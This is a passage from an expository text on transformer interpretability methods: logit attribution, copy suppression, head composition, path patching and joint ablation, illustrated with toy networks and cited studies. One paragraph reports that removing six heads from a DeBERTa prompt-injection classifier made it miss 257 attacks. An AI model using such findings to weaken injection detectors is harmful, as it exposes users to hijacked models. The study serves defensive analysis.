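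In a simple example, the stream has two coordinates, normalisation only divides them by their root mean square, and the difference between the answers' vectors is (1, −1). Component a writes (8, −2) and component b writes (−1, 3), so the final stream is (7, 1), with a root mean square of 5. Then a contributes (8 + 2)/5 = 2 to the logit difference and b contributes (−1 − 3)/5 = −0.8, for a total of 1.2. Subtracting b's contribution would give a difference of 2, but removing b changes the stream to (8, −2), which raises its root mean square to 5.83 and gives a difference of 1.71. A component's contribution therefore only approximates the effect of removing it, even when there are no later components to respond to the removal.

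Measuring the difference between two answers' logits, instead of a single logit, removes one source of error. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the normalisation inflates all the logits together, and this shift cancels in the difference. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) removed top contributors in GPT-2 and compared the change in the answer's own logit with the change in its lead over the strongest rival. The two changes typically had opposite signs in 39% of cases.

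The choice of wrong answer also determines which components the measure detects. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) points out that subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" isolates how GPT-2 picks the right name but hides how it comes to output a name at all, because components that raise both logits equally score zero. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the method to an image model, subtracting the score of a patch that completes a shape as concave background from the score of a patch that completes it as a convex figure.

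### Contributions as a covariance matrix

Repeating the procedure over many prompts gives each component a series of contributions. Their variances and covariances determine how much the total varies:

variance of total = sum of variances + 2 × sum of covariances over all pairs

The covariance of two components is their correlation times both standard deviations. If two heads each have variance 1 and their contributions correlate at −0.8, their sum has variance 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. Without correlation it would be 2, and with a correlation of +0.8 it would be 3.6.

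Opposing heads can therefore make the output more stable. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference on average and the other subtracts 1, so the average total is 2. If the total is normally distributed, the wrong answer comes out ahead on about 8% of prompts when the heads are uncorrelated, and on fewer than 0.1% when their correlation is −0.8.

Less variance is an advantage here because the difference is always the right answer minus the wrong answer. In a classifier with two fixed classes, the output has to vary because its sign determines the class. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a DeBERTa classifier that detects prompt injection (text meant to hijack a language model), using 30,000 prompts. Some heads pushed towards "injection" and others towards "benign". The two sides stayed fairly balanced through most of the network, but on misclassified prompts one side grew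 sharply in the last layers. The paper scores each head by multiplying its logit contribution by measures of its size, so the scores do not add up to the model's output. Removing the six heads with the highest scores on correctly detected attacks made the model miss 257 attacks it had previously detected, out of about 10,000 attacks.

Covariance measures only variation, so a head that contributes −2 on every prompt has zero covariance with every component. Such constant contributions can be large. In a GPT-2-sized model that Oskin trained, components' average activations accounted for about three quarters of the total size of all logit contributions. A covariance matrix is therefore incomplete without the average contributions.

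### Positive correlation and factual recall

If two components' contributions rise and fall together, the components may depend on the same evidence or on separate evidence that tends to occur together. A toy example from Chughtai and colleagues illustrates the second possibility. A network determines whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding 1 if it is divisible by 2, adding 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtracting 1.5. A positive total means yes.

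| Number | Circuit for 2 | Circuit for 3 | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Suppose one circuit detects divisibility by 2 and another detects divisibility by 3. Their contributions correlate at exactly 1 on a test set where every number is divisible by both, like 6, or by neither, like 5. Over all whole numbers, the correlation is 0. To tell whether two circuits use the same evidence or different evidence that coincides in the test set, researchers can vary one piece of evidence at a time, here by adding numbers like 4 and 9. If the circuits used the same evidence, their contributions would still move together.

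The example also shows that the type of relation depends on which output is measured. The circuits behave like the pathways of SUM when the output is the logits, but like those of BOTH when it is the final yes or no, because 6 is classified correctly only if both circuits work.

Chughtai and colleagues argue that language models recall facts in a similar additive way. They studied Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Each prompt has a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation (is in the country of). A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they split each head's contribution by source token and classified the heads by the result:

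- *Subject heads* draw over ten times as much of their contribution to the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They extract facts about the subject even when these are irrelevant. For example, one still raises "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- *Relation heads* have the opposite ratio. They raise many countries, or many sports, with little regard to the subject.
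- *Mixed heads* draw on both sources, so one head makes two separate contributions.

MLPs at the last position also raise the scores of many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. Most of these mechanisms are too weak or unspecific to solve the task alone, but their contributions overlap on "Italy".

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether relation heads depend on the subject by patching the strongest ones, and average performance did not fall. Since these heads contribute nearly the same amount for every subject, their contributions should be almost uncorrelated with those of subject heads across prompts that share a relation, even though both raise the answer's score every time. The evidence comes from a small handwritten dataset of prompts for which the model already ranked the right answer in its top ten. Splitting contributions by source token is also imperfect,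 because subject information reaches the relation tokens before the heads attend to them.

Chughtai and colleagues exclude identical components from their definition of additivity. But even two heads that read the same evidence behave like SUM, not EITHER, if their contributions add. They can look redundant if the researcher records only the top-ranked token, since the answer may still rank first after either contribution is removed.

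### Negative correlation and copy suppression

Two heads' contributions can be negatively correlated because the later head reads the earlier head's output and writes in the opposite direction. They can also be negatively correlated because both heads respond to the same feature of the prompt with opposite signs. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher can remove the earlier head's output from the later head's input and leave everything else unchanged. The later head's opposing contribution disappears if it was a response to the earlier head and persists if both heads were responding to the prompt.

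Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the IOI circuit's negative name movers, is a case of the first kind. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains its effect on names as one instance of a general function. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict another "love" because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

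Part of their evidence comes from the head's weights. They calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single vocabulary token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the stream predicted a single token, and in 95.7% of cases it attended most to an earlier occurrence of that token. The match was much weaker when they used the token's ordinary embedding instead of its prediction, so the head does more than detect repeated tokens.

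They also tested the explanation on OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's type of training data. Among the 5% of cases in which the head improved predictions most, 80% of a sample met their criteria for copy suppression. They then deleted everything else the head does. They kept only output that lowers the logit of the attended token itself, and only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. With D as the average KL divergence from the intact model,

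effect explained = 1 − D with only copy suppression kept / D with the head's whole direct effect removed

Both restrictions together preserved 76.9% of the effect, compared with 95.2% for the restriction on attention alone and 81.1% for the restriction on output alone. The attention filter is loose, since it lets through about 50 tokens in a context of 1,000. The explanation also does not predict when the head will suppress a token or how strongly.

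Whether the head exists to improve calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) is a separate question. Removing its direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, while most other heads increase overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues say the effect on calibration could be a side effect. They also suggest that such heads may form to correct early, indiscriminate copying, and propose studying models during training.

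*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) does so for models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters, which go through a phase of preferring the wrong answer more often than chance. At the low point of that phase, the smallest model had a logit difference of −0.753. Replacing only one head's parameters with their values from the end of training raised the difference to +0.849. Across the three sizes, the transplant closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the fully trained model. This fits the copying explanation, but at least 32% of the gap remained, so other parts of the model must also change.

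In the trained models, replacing this suppressing head lowers the logit difference by 1.59 to 2.66. In IOI, by contrast, head 10.7 lowers the correct answer's logit because that answer is itself a copied name. A suppressor's sign in direct logit attribution therefore depends on whether the token it suppresses is correct.

### Suppression in other tasks

Later studies describe suppression that serves different purposes. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), language models list several answers to one question, such as cities in a country. At each step, MLPs promote all the possible answers, while both attention and MLPs suppress those already given. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports heads that enforce the rules of a number-placement puzzle. If a digit already appears in a column, one head lowers the digit's logit in every cell of that column,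 and if the digit is absent, the head raises that logit. Both examples would produce negative correlations on some prompts simply because the task involves ruling out options.

Components can also suppress an answer in response to an instruction. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-chat to complete a factual statement without giving the correct answer. About 35 of the model's more than 1,000 components were enough to reproduce the suppression reliably.

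The evidence is weaker for suppression that causes errors. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) attributes mistakes in counting letters to late components that override a correct intermediate answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention accounts for 9 percentage points of suppression and its MLP for another 8. But these figures measure probability, which can fall for the right answer even if its logit doesn't. Direct logit attribution on each answer separately would show whether a component lowers the right answer's logit or raises a wrong answer's.

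### How much of the output cancels

Oskin reports that, across 18 models, opposing contributions are typically seven times as large as the net contribution, and 20 times as large in the GPT-2-sized model. The paper's abstract compares the opposing contributions with "the mass carrying" the prediction, which can be mistaken for total support. When the net is positive, total support must exceed opposition. With a net of 1 and opposition of 7, support is 8, so opposition is about 88% of support.

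The degree of suppression, a measure from medical statistics, expresses this cancellation on a fixed scale. *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* (2026) gives the example of a treatment that raises a risk by 0.60 through blood pressure, lowers it by 0.55 through inflammation, and raises it by 0.10 directly. The net effect is 0.15 and the sizes of the three effects add up to 1.25, so the degree of suppression is 1 − 0.15/1.25 = 0.88. The same formula gives 1 − 1/15 = 0.93 for Oskin's typical ratio.

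These figures depend on the unit of analysis. Oskin counts single neurons and single attention channels (the numbers that make up a head's internal output), and the GPT-2-sized model has 46,080 of these in total. A count by head would miss contributions that cancel within a head. The figures depend even more on which total is used. When components are added in order from the largest positive contribution, the first 53 reach 90% of the net, but reaching 90% of all support takes 11,974. Those 53 provide only about 4% of the support, and the rest offsets opposition.

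Most of the opposition does not appear to target a particular token. Oskin collected pairs of contexts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, then examined the losing token in each. The losing token's ratio of opposition to support was between 0.86 and 0.96, within 0.02 of the ratio for another plausible token that was not one of the two the model was choosing between. Removing the eight components that most opposed the losing token raised its logit by about as much as the same operation raised the other token's.

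The test included GPT-2 small, so its result seems to conflict with McDougall and colleagues' finding. But head 10.7 has 64 channels, or 0.14% of the components counted, and Oskin did not select the losing tokens for having been copied, so a median over such pairs could easily miss a head that acts strongly in particular contexts. The test does show that a large total of negative contributions is not evidence of many dedicated suppressors.

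### Early layers and indirect effects

The contributions of early components still add up correctly, but they are harder to interpret because later layers can use, transform or remove an early component's output. For example, induction head 5.5 in the IOI circuit affects the answer through later heads. A dot product between its output and the names' unembedding vectors does not measure this indirect effect.

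The vectors that early components write may also have little to do with tokens. Oskin compared what middle-layer components write with what later components respond to. The correlation was −0.02 when Oskin used the unembedding matrix to interpret the writing side, but +0.28 for the same connections when Oskin measured both sides in the reading layer's terms.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a more misleading case in a four-layer transformer. They measured how much of a head's output b remained in the residual stream a with the projection ratio a · b / ‖b‖², which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For head 2 of layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 until layer 2, where six heads removed about 90% of the head's output. When they hid the output from those six heads, the ratio after layer 2's attention was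 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the six heads were responding to that output.

Over 30 text samples, the early head's logit contributions and the erasing contributions correlated at −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled 61% of the early head's contribution on average. With these two values, the variance formula gives a combined variance of about 54% of the early head's own. Janiak and colleagues interpret the negative correlation as clearing space in the stream once other components have used the information. It is unrelated to suppressing a wrong answer.

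Direct logit attribution nevertheless suggests that the early head helps predict "bottom" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, the head's apparent support for "bottom" over "top" barely changed, so it was not using the prompt to favour that word. The same replacement strongly affected the other highly ranked heads. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and combining attribution with activation patching.

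When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors together from the GPT-2-sized model, the answer's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components then computed something different. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) found that, in a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, direct logit attribution consistently selected larger circuits than patching did, though the size of each circuit depended on an arbitrary cut-off.

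## Tracing which component feeds which

Correlation between two components is symmetric, but dependency has a direction, which layer order partly determines. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 can depend on S-inhibition head 8.6, but 8.6 cannot depend on 9.9, because heads read only what earlier layers have written. Layer order doesn't show whether 9.9 uses anything from 8.6 or whether both respond to the same earlier signal. To find out, researchers can compare the two heads' weights to see whether the later head is able to read what the earlier one writes, or they can alter what passes between the heads and measure the effect.

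### Query, key and value composition

Two matrices describe what a head does. W_OV converts the vector at an attended position into the vector that the head writes. W_QK determines where the head attends: the attention score between positions i and j is proportional to x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where x_i is the residual stream at the position that attends (the query side) and x_j is the stream at the position it may attend to (the key side). An earlier head can therefore feed a later one in three ways:

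- In *query composition*, the earlier head changes what the later head looks for. S-inhibition heads feed name movers this way.
- In *key composition*, it changes how well other positions match. Previous-token heads label each token with the token before it, so an induction head at the second "John" can find the token that followed the first.
- In *value composition*, it changes the information that the later head moves. Duplicate-token heads feed S-inhibition heads this way.

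Elhage and colleagues score each route from the weights alone. If W is the earlier head's W_OV and R is the matrix through which the later head reads, then

C = ‖R W‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. R is the transpose of W_QK for queries, W_QK itself for keys, and the later head's W_OV for values. C is 0 if the later head ignores every direction the earlier one writes in, and 1 only if each uses a single direction and the two coincide.

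In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the Wang who led the IOI study) proves that C² is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions one head writes and those another reads, with more weight on the directions each head uses strongly. For randomly oriented heads, C² averages exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so the chance level of C is about 0.036.

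This averaging can hide a working connection. Suppose two heads each use 64 directions with equal strength, share exactly one of them, and are otherwise at right angles. Then C² is 1/64 × 1/64, so C is about 0.016, which is less than half the chance level. Yet a signal along the shared direction gets through perfectly.

### Communication channels

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, ran into this problem in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads that the IOI study had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Their solution was to split each head's matrix by singular value decomposition:

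W_OV = s₀u₀v₀ᵀ + s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃u₆₃v₆₃ᵀ

Each of the 64 terms reads along one direction v, scales the result by a strength s, and writes it along one direction u. Scoring the terms separately avoids the dilution. In the example above, the term that writes along the shared direction scores 0.125 and the other 63 score 0.

In the trained model, one term usually stood out. The alignment between term 2 of S-inhibition head 8.6 (counting from zero) and the query side of name mover 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for the head's other terms. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two such terms for its connection to the S-inhibition heads. Merullo and colleagues call these directions communication channels. They found no outlying term between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. Other evidence supports that link well, so it may be spread over many directions.

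Next they checked whether the model uses the channels. Their inhibition score is the name mover's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. Deleting the best-aligned term from a single S-inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7% to 14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the best-aligned term in each of the four heads, the score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only each head's strongest term instead lowered it to 0.04, so the channel differs from the direction in which a head writes most.

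Replacing head 8.10's whole output with a multiple of its channel direction made the name mover avoid either the first or the second name, depending on the multiple's sign, regardless of which name was repeated. This matches the position signal that the IOI study had found by scrambling prompts. The channels can also be used outside IOI, in a task where the model has to name the one object missing from a second list. Setting three channels according to the right answer's place in the list raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three objects.

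However, high alignment did not always mean that 9.9 relied on a component. A search of the weights for other heads that feed 9.9 found head 8.3, through its term 0, as the strongest new candidate, but deleting that term changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 may instead mark words that could plausibly come next, since it attends from "eating" to "pork" but much less from "drinking" to "pork". Adding its direction to the stream shifted 9.9's attention slightly towards such words on average, but inconsistently.

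### A map of all possible connections

Wang applied the undecomposed score to every connection in seven models, including those to and from single neurons. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the earlier head can feed the later one's query, key or value input, which gives 28,512 candidate links. Random orientation was too weak a baseline for selecting among them, because 47% scored at least two standard deviations above it. Many others scored well below it, including 65% of value links. In Pythia-160m, a model with public training checkpoints, most query and key links were already above chance after 1,000 training steps, while low scores became common only later.

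To find links that are exceptional even for a trained model, Wang compared each candidate with others of the same type and the same distance in layers:

z = (C − median C of the group) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation of the group)

The constant makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when scores are normally distributed. Wang then chose a cut-off intended to keep false discoveries to 5% of the selected links, which left 1,051 links. A false discovery here is a link whose alignment is ordinary for its group, so the 5% does not measure how many of the links the model uses. The method also assumes that strong links are rare within each group.

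The selected links connect 133 of the 144 heads. Wang weighted each pair of heads by how many of its three routes had been selected, then grouped the heads with the Louvain algorithm, which moves heads between groups to maximise the link weight inside groups relative to chance. This step ignores direction, so a community is a set of heads with many links among them, rather than a chain from input to output. The algorithm found five communities of 19 to 38 heads. Their borders shifted somewhat when Wang reran it with different random seeds, but the five heads with the strongest induction attention were always in the same community, along with name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Only two of those five heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are among the induction heads of the IOI circuit. Head 4.11 was also the top-scoring key writer into all five heads with the strongest induction attention. This is compatible with Merullo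 and colleagues' null result, because a head can outscore all others without any single term of its matrix standing out.

### Ablating the induction community

Wang tested the community on text made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Since the tokens are random, a model can predict the second half only by copying. The *induction gain* is the average loss on the first half minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, it is 12.40 nats. The table gives the share of this gain that mean ablation removes.

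| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Rest of community | Whole community | Random heads outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
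| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

The last column gives the median result for five random sets of heads, each as large as the whole community. Values above 100% mean that the model predicted the copy worse than the original. The GPT-Neo result is uninformative because removing random heads also destroys most of the model's gain, and in Pythia-2.8B the community contains 43% of all heads. In three models, one or two of the five induction heads lie outside the community.

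The most striking row is GPT-2 medium, where the five heads that look most like induction heads account for less than 5% of the copying and the heads linked to them account for most of it. A search based on attention patterns would have missed the linked heads.

In GPT-2 small, the redundancy is among the 25 heads in the community that are not induction heads. Removing head 4.11 destroys 1.9% and removing the other 24 destroys 13.5%, but removing all 25 together destroys 72.9%, which is 57.5 points more than the sum of the separate effects. The interaction between these 25 heads and the five induction heads is negative, which is a sign of dependency. Removing the induction heads alone destroys 60.8%, so the two groups' separate effects sum to 133.7%, while removing the whole community destroys 94.7%, a difference of −39.0 points. Wang attributes the results to redundancy because removing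 the whole community destroys more than the sum of its parts' separate effects. That is true when the community is split into the induction heads, head 4.11 and the other 24, whose effects sum to 76.2%, but not for the two-way split in the table.

Both signs would fit a chain in which the induction heads need a signal that either 4.11 or some of the other 24 heads can supply. The negative value is weaker evidence, because copying that is already mostly gone cannot fall much further. Even if the two removals acted independently, each cutting the remaining gain by the same percentage as it does alone, removing both would destroy 89% of the gain and the interaction would still be negative. The effect of removing only the 24 heads is also not clearly distinguishable from chance, since removing one matched random set destroyed 36.1%.

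### Path patching

Wang describes the map as one of "potential connectivity, not traffic". To measure traffic, a researcher has to intervene on a connection. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 is too blunt for this, because the change reaches every later component at once. Path patching, which the IOI study introduced and also used to measure direct effects on the logits, can isolate a head's effect on a single later component. The version below tests whether 8.6 feeds the query of name mover 9.9:

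1. Run the model on an original prompt and on a changed one, such as a prompt with three unrelated names, and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with all heads held at their original outputs, except 8.6, which takes its output from the changed prompt. Record the query that 9.9 computes from the resulting stream, and discard the rest of this run.
3. Run the original prompt normally, but give 9.9 the recorded query. Let everything after 9.9 recompute.
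4. Measure how far the logit difference and 9.9's attention to each name have moved, and average over many prompts.

If head 9.9 uses the signal from head 8.6, 9.9's attention should shift towards "John" and the logit difference should fall. Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks routes that run through them. Routes through MLPs stay open unless the researcher freezes the MLPs as well.

A two-component network shows how this splits a total effect. Component a writes twice the input, component b writes the square of what is in the stream, and the output is the input plus what both components write. For an input of 1, a writes 2, b reads 3 and writes 9, and the output is 12. For a changed input of 0, a would write 0. Replacing a's 2 with this 0 everywhere, while keeping the input at 1, lowers the output to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, a total effect of 10. Replacing it only in what b reads gives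 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so 8 of the 10 pass through b. Replacing it only in what a adds directly to the output gives 1 + 0 + 9 = 10, which accounts for the other 2.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of pathways. They rewrite the network so that every pathway has its own copy of the input, then feed the original prompt to the pathways that a hypothesis names as important and a changed prompt to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same. Their score is

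proportion explained = 1 − average change with only the unimportant pathways altered / average change with all pathways altered

They applied it to the standard account of induction in a two-layer model without MLPs. In that account, an induction head's keys come from a previous-token head, while its queries and values come directly from the token embeddings. They measured the loss on 100,000 text samples and counted only pathways through the two induction heads. The account explained 64% of the effect for values, 49% for queries and about 53% for keys, but only 28% when they tested all three claims together. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and pass on a transformed copy of it. Including these copies in the account raised the joint figure to 49% but led to almost no improvement for keys. Even a real, well-documented connection can therefore carry only part of what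 the later component uses.

### What each method can get wrong

Weight alignment can overstate a connection, as with head 8.3, because the weights alone do not determine what a head writes on a given prompt. It can also understate one by averaging over many unused directions. A score of exactly zero would rule out a direct connection, but the earlier component could still affect the later one through an intermediate component. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Pythia, rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between tokens, and Wang's formula has no term for this rotation. Merullo and colleagues list this as a limitation of composition scores.

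Path patching measures actual effects but, like resample ablation, it can combine values that never occur together. Suppose the changed prompt swaps the order of the names and the researcher patches only the path from head 8.6 to head 9.9. Head 9.9 then receives one signal to avoid the second name, while the other three S-inhibition heads still signal it to avoid the first. The four signals would normally agree, since all four heads track the same repeated name. The measured effect may therefore differ from what 8.6 contributes when the signals agree. Path patching can also miss a connection because the four signals are redundant, as single ablations can.

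Patching a single direction can activate a route that is normally dormant, a related risk that Makelov and colleagues named the subspace illusion. Merullo and colleagues responded by patching their channels between closely matched IOI prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and made the model switch to the other name in 35% of cases, compared with 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for the task. A large effect alone does not rule out the illusion. It is better evidence that Merullo and colleagues identified the channels from the model's weights, rather than by searching for the direction with the greatest effect.

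### When the two methods agree

Path patching and alignment scores fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a second result from either. An effect under path patching rules out the possibility that an aligned connection is unused on those prompts. Exceptional alignment makes it less likely that the patching effect is an artefact of mixing prompts, because the scores involve no prompts. The alignment also identifies the direction that carries the signal, and a researcher can delete or rescale that direction as a third test.

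The connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers passes all three tests in GPT-2 small, although Merullo and colleagues already knew which heads to examine. They repeated the comparison in Pythia-160m, where they had no published circuit to start from. Path patching on IOI pointed to head 6.6 as an S-inhibition head feeding name mover 9.5. A single term of 6.6 dominated the alignment between the two heads.

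Tracing connections between neurons covers more components but gives weaker evidence. In GPT-2 small, Wang found 2,066 pairs in which the direction one neuron writes and the direction a later neuron reads have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5. None would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activity of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Some of that correlation could come from a common cause, so an intervention is more informative. Mean-ablating the 1,000 neurons most strongly aligned with the five induction heads removed 19.5% of the induction gain, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. Ablating only the top 100 removed 0.6%.

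## Removing two components together

Weight comparisons and path patching can trace a signal from one component to another, but two redundant components may exchange no signal. Joint ablation detects both redundancy and dependency, and it extends to any number of components.

### From pairs to larger sets

Write D(ab) for the damage from removing a and b together. The interaction of the pair is then D(ab) − D(a) − D(b). With three components, part of the joint damage may remain after subtracting the three separate damages and the interactions of all three pairs. This remainder is the three-way interaction:

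I(abc) = D(abc) + [D(a) + D(b) + D(c)] − [D(ab) + D(bc) + D(ac)]

For a set T of any size, the rule is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · D(R), summed over all non-empty subsets R of T

where |T| is the number of components in T. In the other direction, the damage from removing a set equals the sum of the interaction terms of all its non-empty subsets, counting each separate damage as a one-component term. Mathematicians call this a Möbius expansion. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive it for noising, but it holds for any network and any measure of damage, because it only rearranges the measured values.

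Wang's ablations in GPT-2 small suggested that the induction heads depend on a signal that either head 4.11 or some of the heads linked to it can supply. A three-component network has the same structure if its output is 1 when a and at least one of b and c work. The table compares this network with one in which any one component is enough and one that needs all three. Each cell gives the damage, then the interaction term.

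| Removed | Needs a, and b or c | Needs any one | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| a and b | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| a and c | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| b and c | 1, +1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| a, b and c | 1, −1 | 1, +1 | 1, +1 |

In the first network, b and c are redundant, so their interaction is +1. But once a is removed, the output is already 0, so removing b and c does no further damage. The three-way term of −1 accounts for this. In general, a three-way interaction is the interaction of two components with the third removed, minus their interaction with the third intact.

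Any search that stops at pairs fails on the second network, because removing any one or two components does no damage. The last row also shows that a three-way term is +1 both when any one component is enough and when all three are necessary, so its sign has no simple meaning. A positive sign indicates redundancy only for pairs.

### What the sign of a pair's interaction means

Reading a positive interaction as redundancy (as in EITHER) and a negative one as dependency (as in BOTH) assumes that both components help. If a component does harm, removing it improves the output, so the damage from removing it is negative. A positive interaction can then mean that the component does less harm without the other component, so its harm depends on that other component.

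A negative interaction can also arise because one removal repairs the damage from another. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, found an extreme example in the language model SmolLM2-1.7B. Each row of an MLP's output matrix determines one coordinate of what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Zeroing row 161 of this matrix in layer 7 raised the loss by 287.2%, and zeroing row 749 raised it by 2.2%, but zeroing both raised it by only 2.1%. They repeated the measurements with a separate implementation to rule out a programming error and got the same values.

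Removing both rows does far less damage than the more harmful of the two single removals, so row 749 must do harm when row 161 is missing. This differs from the pathways of BOTH, where removing both does as much damage as removing either. Tzanakakis and colleagues do not propose a mechanism. The sign of the interaction also varied within the layer. A third row, 227, interacted positively with row 749 (+71.8 percentage points) and negatively with row 161 (−119.5 points).

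The interaction depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose each of two removals halves the probability of the right answer, from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In probability, the interaction is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25. In log probability, the interaction is 0, because each removal lowers the log probability by 0.69 whether or not the other has happened. A small negative interaction is weak evidence of dependency unless it also appears on other scales.

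### Adding components reverses the sign

Several studies use the opposite rule and call components redundant when removing them together does less damage than the separate removals do in total. Jain and colleagues described a pair of Gemma heads as strongly redundant, and that pair had a negative interaction of this kind. The reasoning is that overlapping components share part of their effect, so adding their separate effects counts the shared part twice.

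That reasoning is correct for experiments that add components to a network in which both are missing. The toy networks then give these results:

| Network | Gain from a alone | Gain from b alone | Gain from both | Joint gain minus separate gains | Interaction on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| BOTH | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| SUM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns always have the same size and opposite signs, because both come from the same four measurements. If Y is the output with both components present, Y₀ the output with neither, and Y_a and Y_b the outputs with only one of them, then

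joint gain minus separate gains = Y − Y_a − Y_b + Y₀

interaction on removal = −(Y − Y_a − Y_b + Y₀)

The double-counting argument fails when researchers remove components. If a and b are true copies, removing either one does little damage because the other still works, so the two separate damages have no shared part to count twice. Researchers who apply the rule for adding components to removal data therefore mistake dependency for redundancy.

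### Three-way ablation in a single-cell model

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested sets of three components in Geneformer, the transformer trained on gene activity. The components were features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each of the eight triplets had one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. In seven triplets, the features had the same or related biological labels, such as cell division. The eighth combined cell division with DNA repair.

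For each triplet, Kendiukhov zeroed every combination of the features in 200 cells and measured the change in features at layer 17. The measure was Cohen's d, the shift in a feature's average activity divided by its spread. The ratio

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. It averaged 0.59 for the seven triplets with related labels, compared with 0.74 for pairs in an earlier study. Of 5,000 cases, each a triplet's effect on one later feature, 94.1% fell below the sum and only seven rose above it.

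Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer is highly redundant, that the redundancy increases as more features are removed, and that synergy is almost absent. As evidence, Kendiukhov notes that removing a third feature after the first two had almost no further effect. On this interpretation, two features already capture most of what the model represents about a biological process, and the third duplicates them.

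The toy networks support the opposite conclusion. The ratio is 1 in SUM, 0.5 in BOTH, and 1/3 in a network that needs all three components. In EITHER, the ratio is infinite because the separate damages are 0. Ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 are below 1, which suggests dependency. Dependency also predicts a negligible effect from the third removal, whereas removing the last of three copies should do the most damage. The only candidates for redundancy are the seven cases above the sum, which Kendiukhov counts as synergy.

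Dependency is plausible here because the features come from successive layers. If the layer-0 feature helps to produce the layer-5 feature, zeroing the first also removes part of the second, so zeroing the second afterwards has less effect. The triplet that mixed two biological processes had a ratio of 0.56, close to the others. If the features in those other triplets duplicated knowledge about one process, their ratios should have differed from that of the mixed triplet. With only one mixed triplet, this comparison is suggestive at best.

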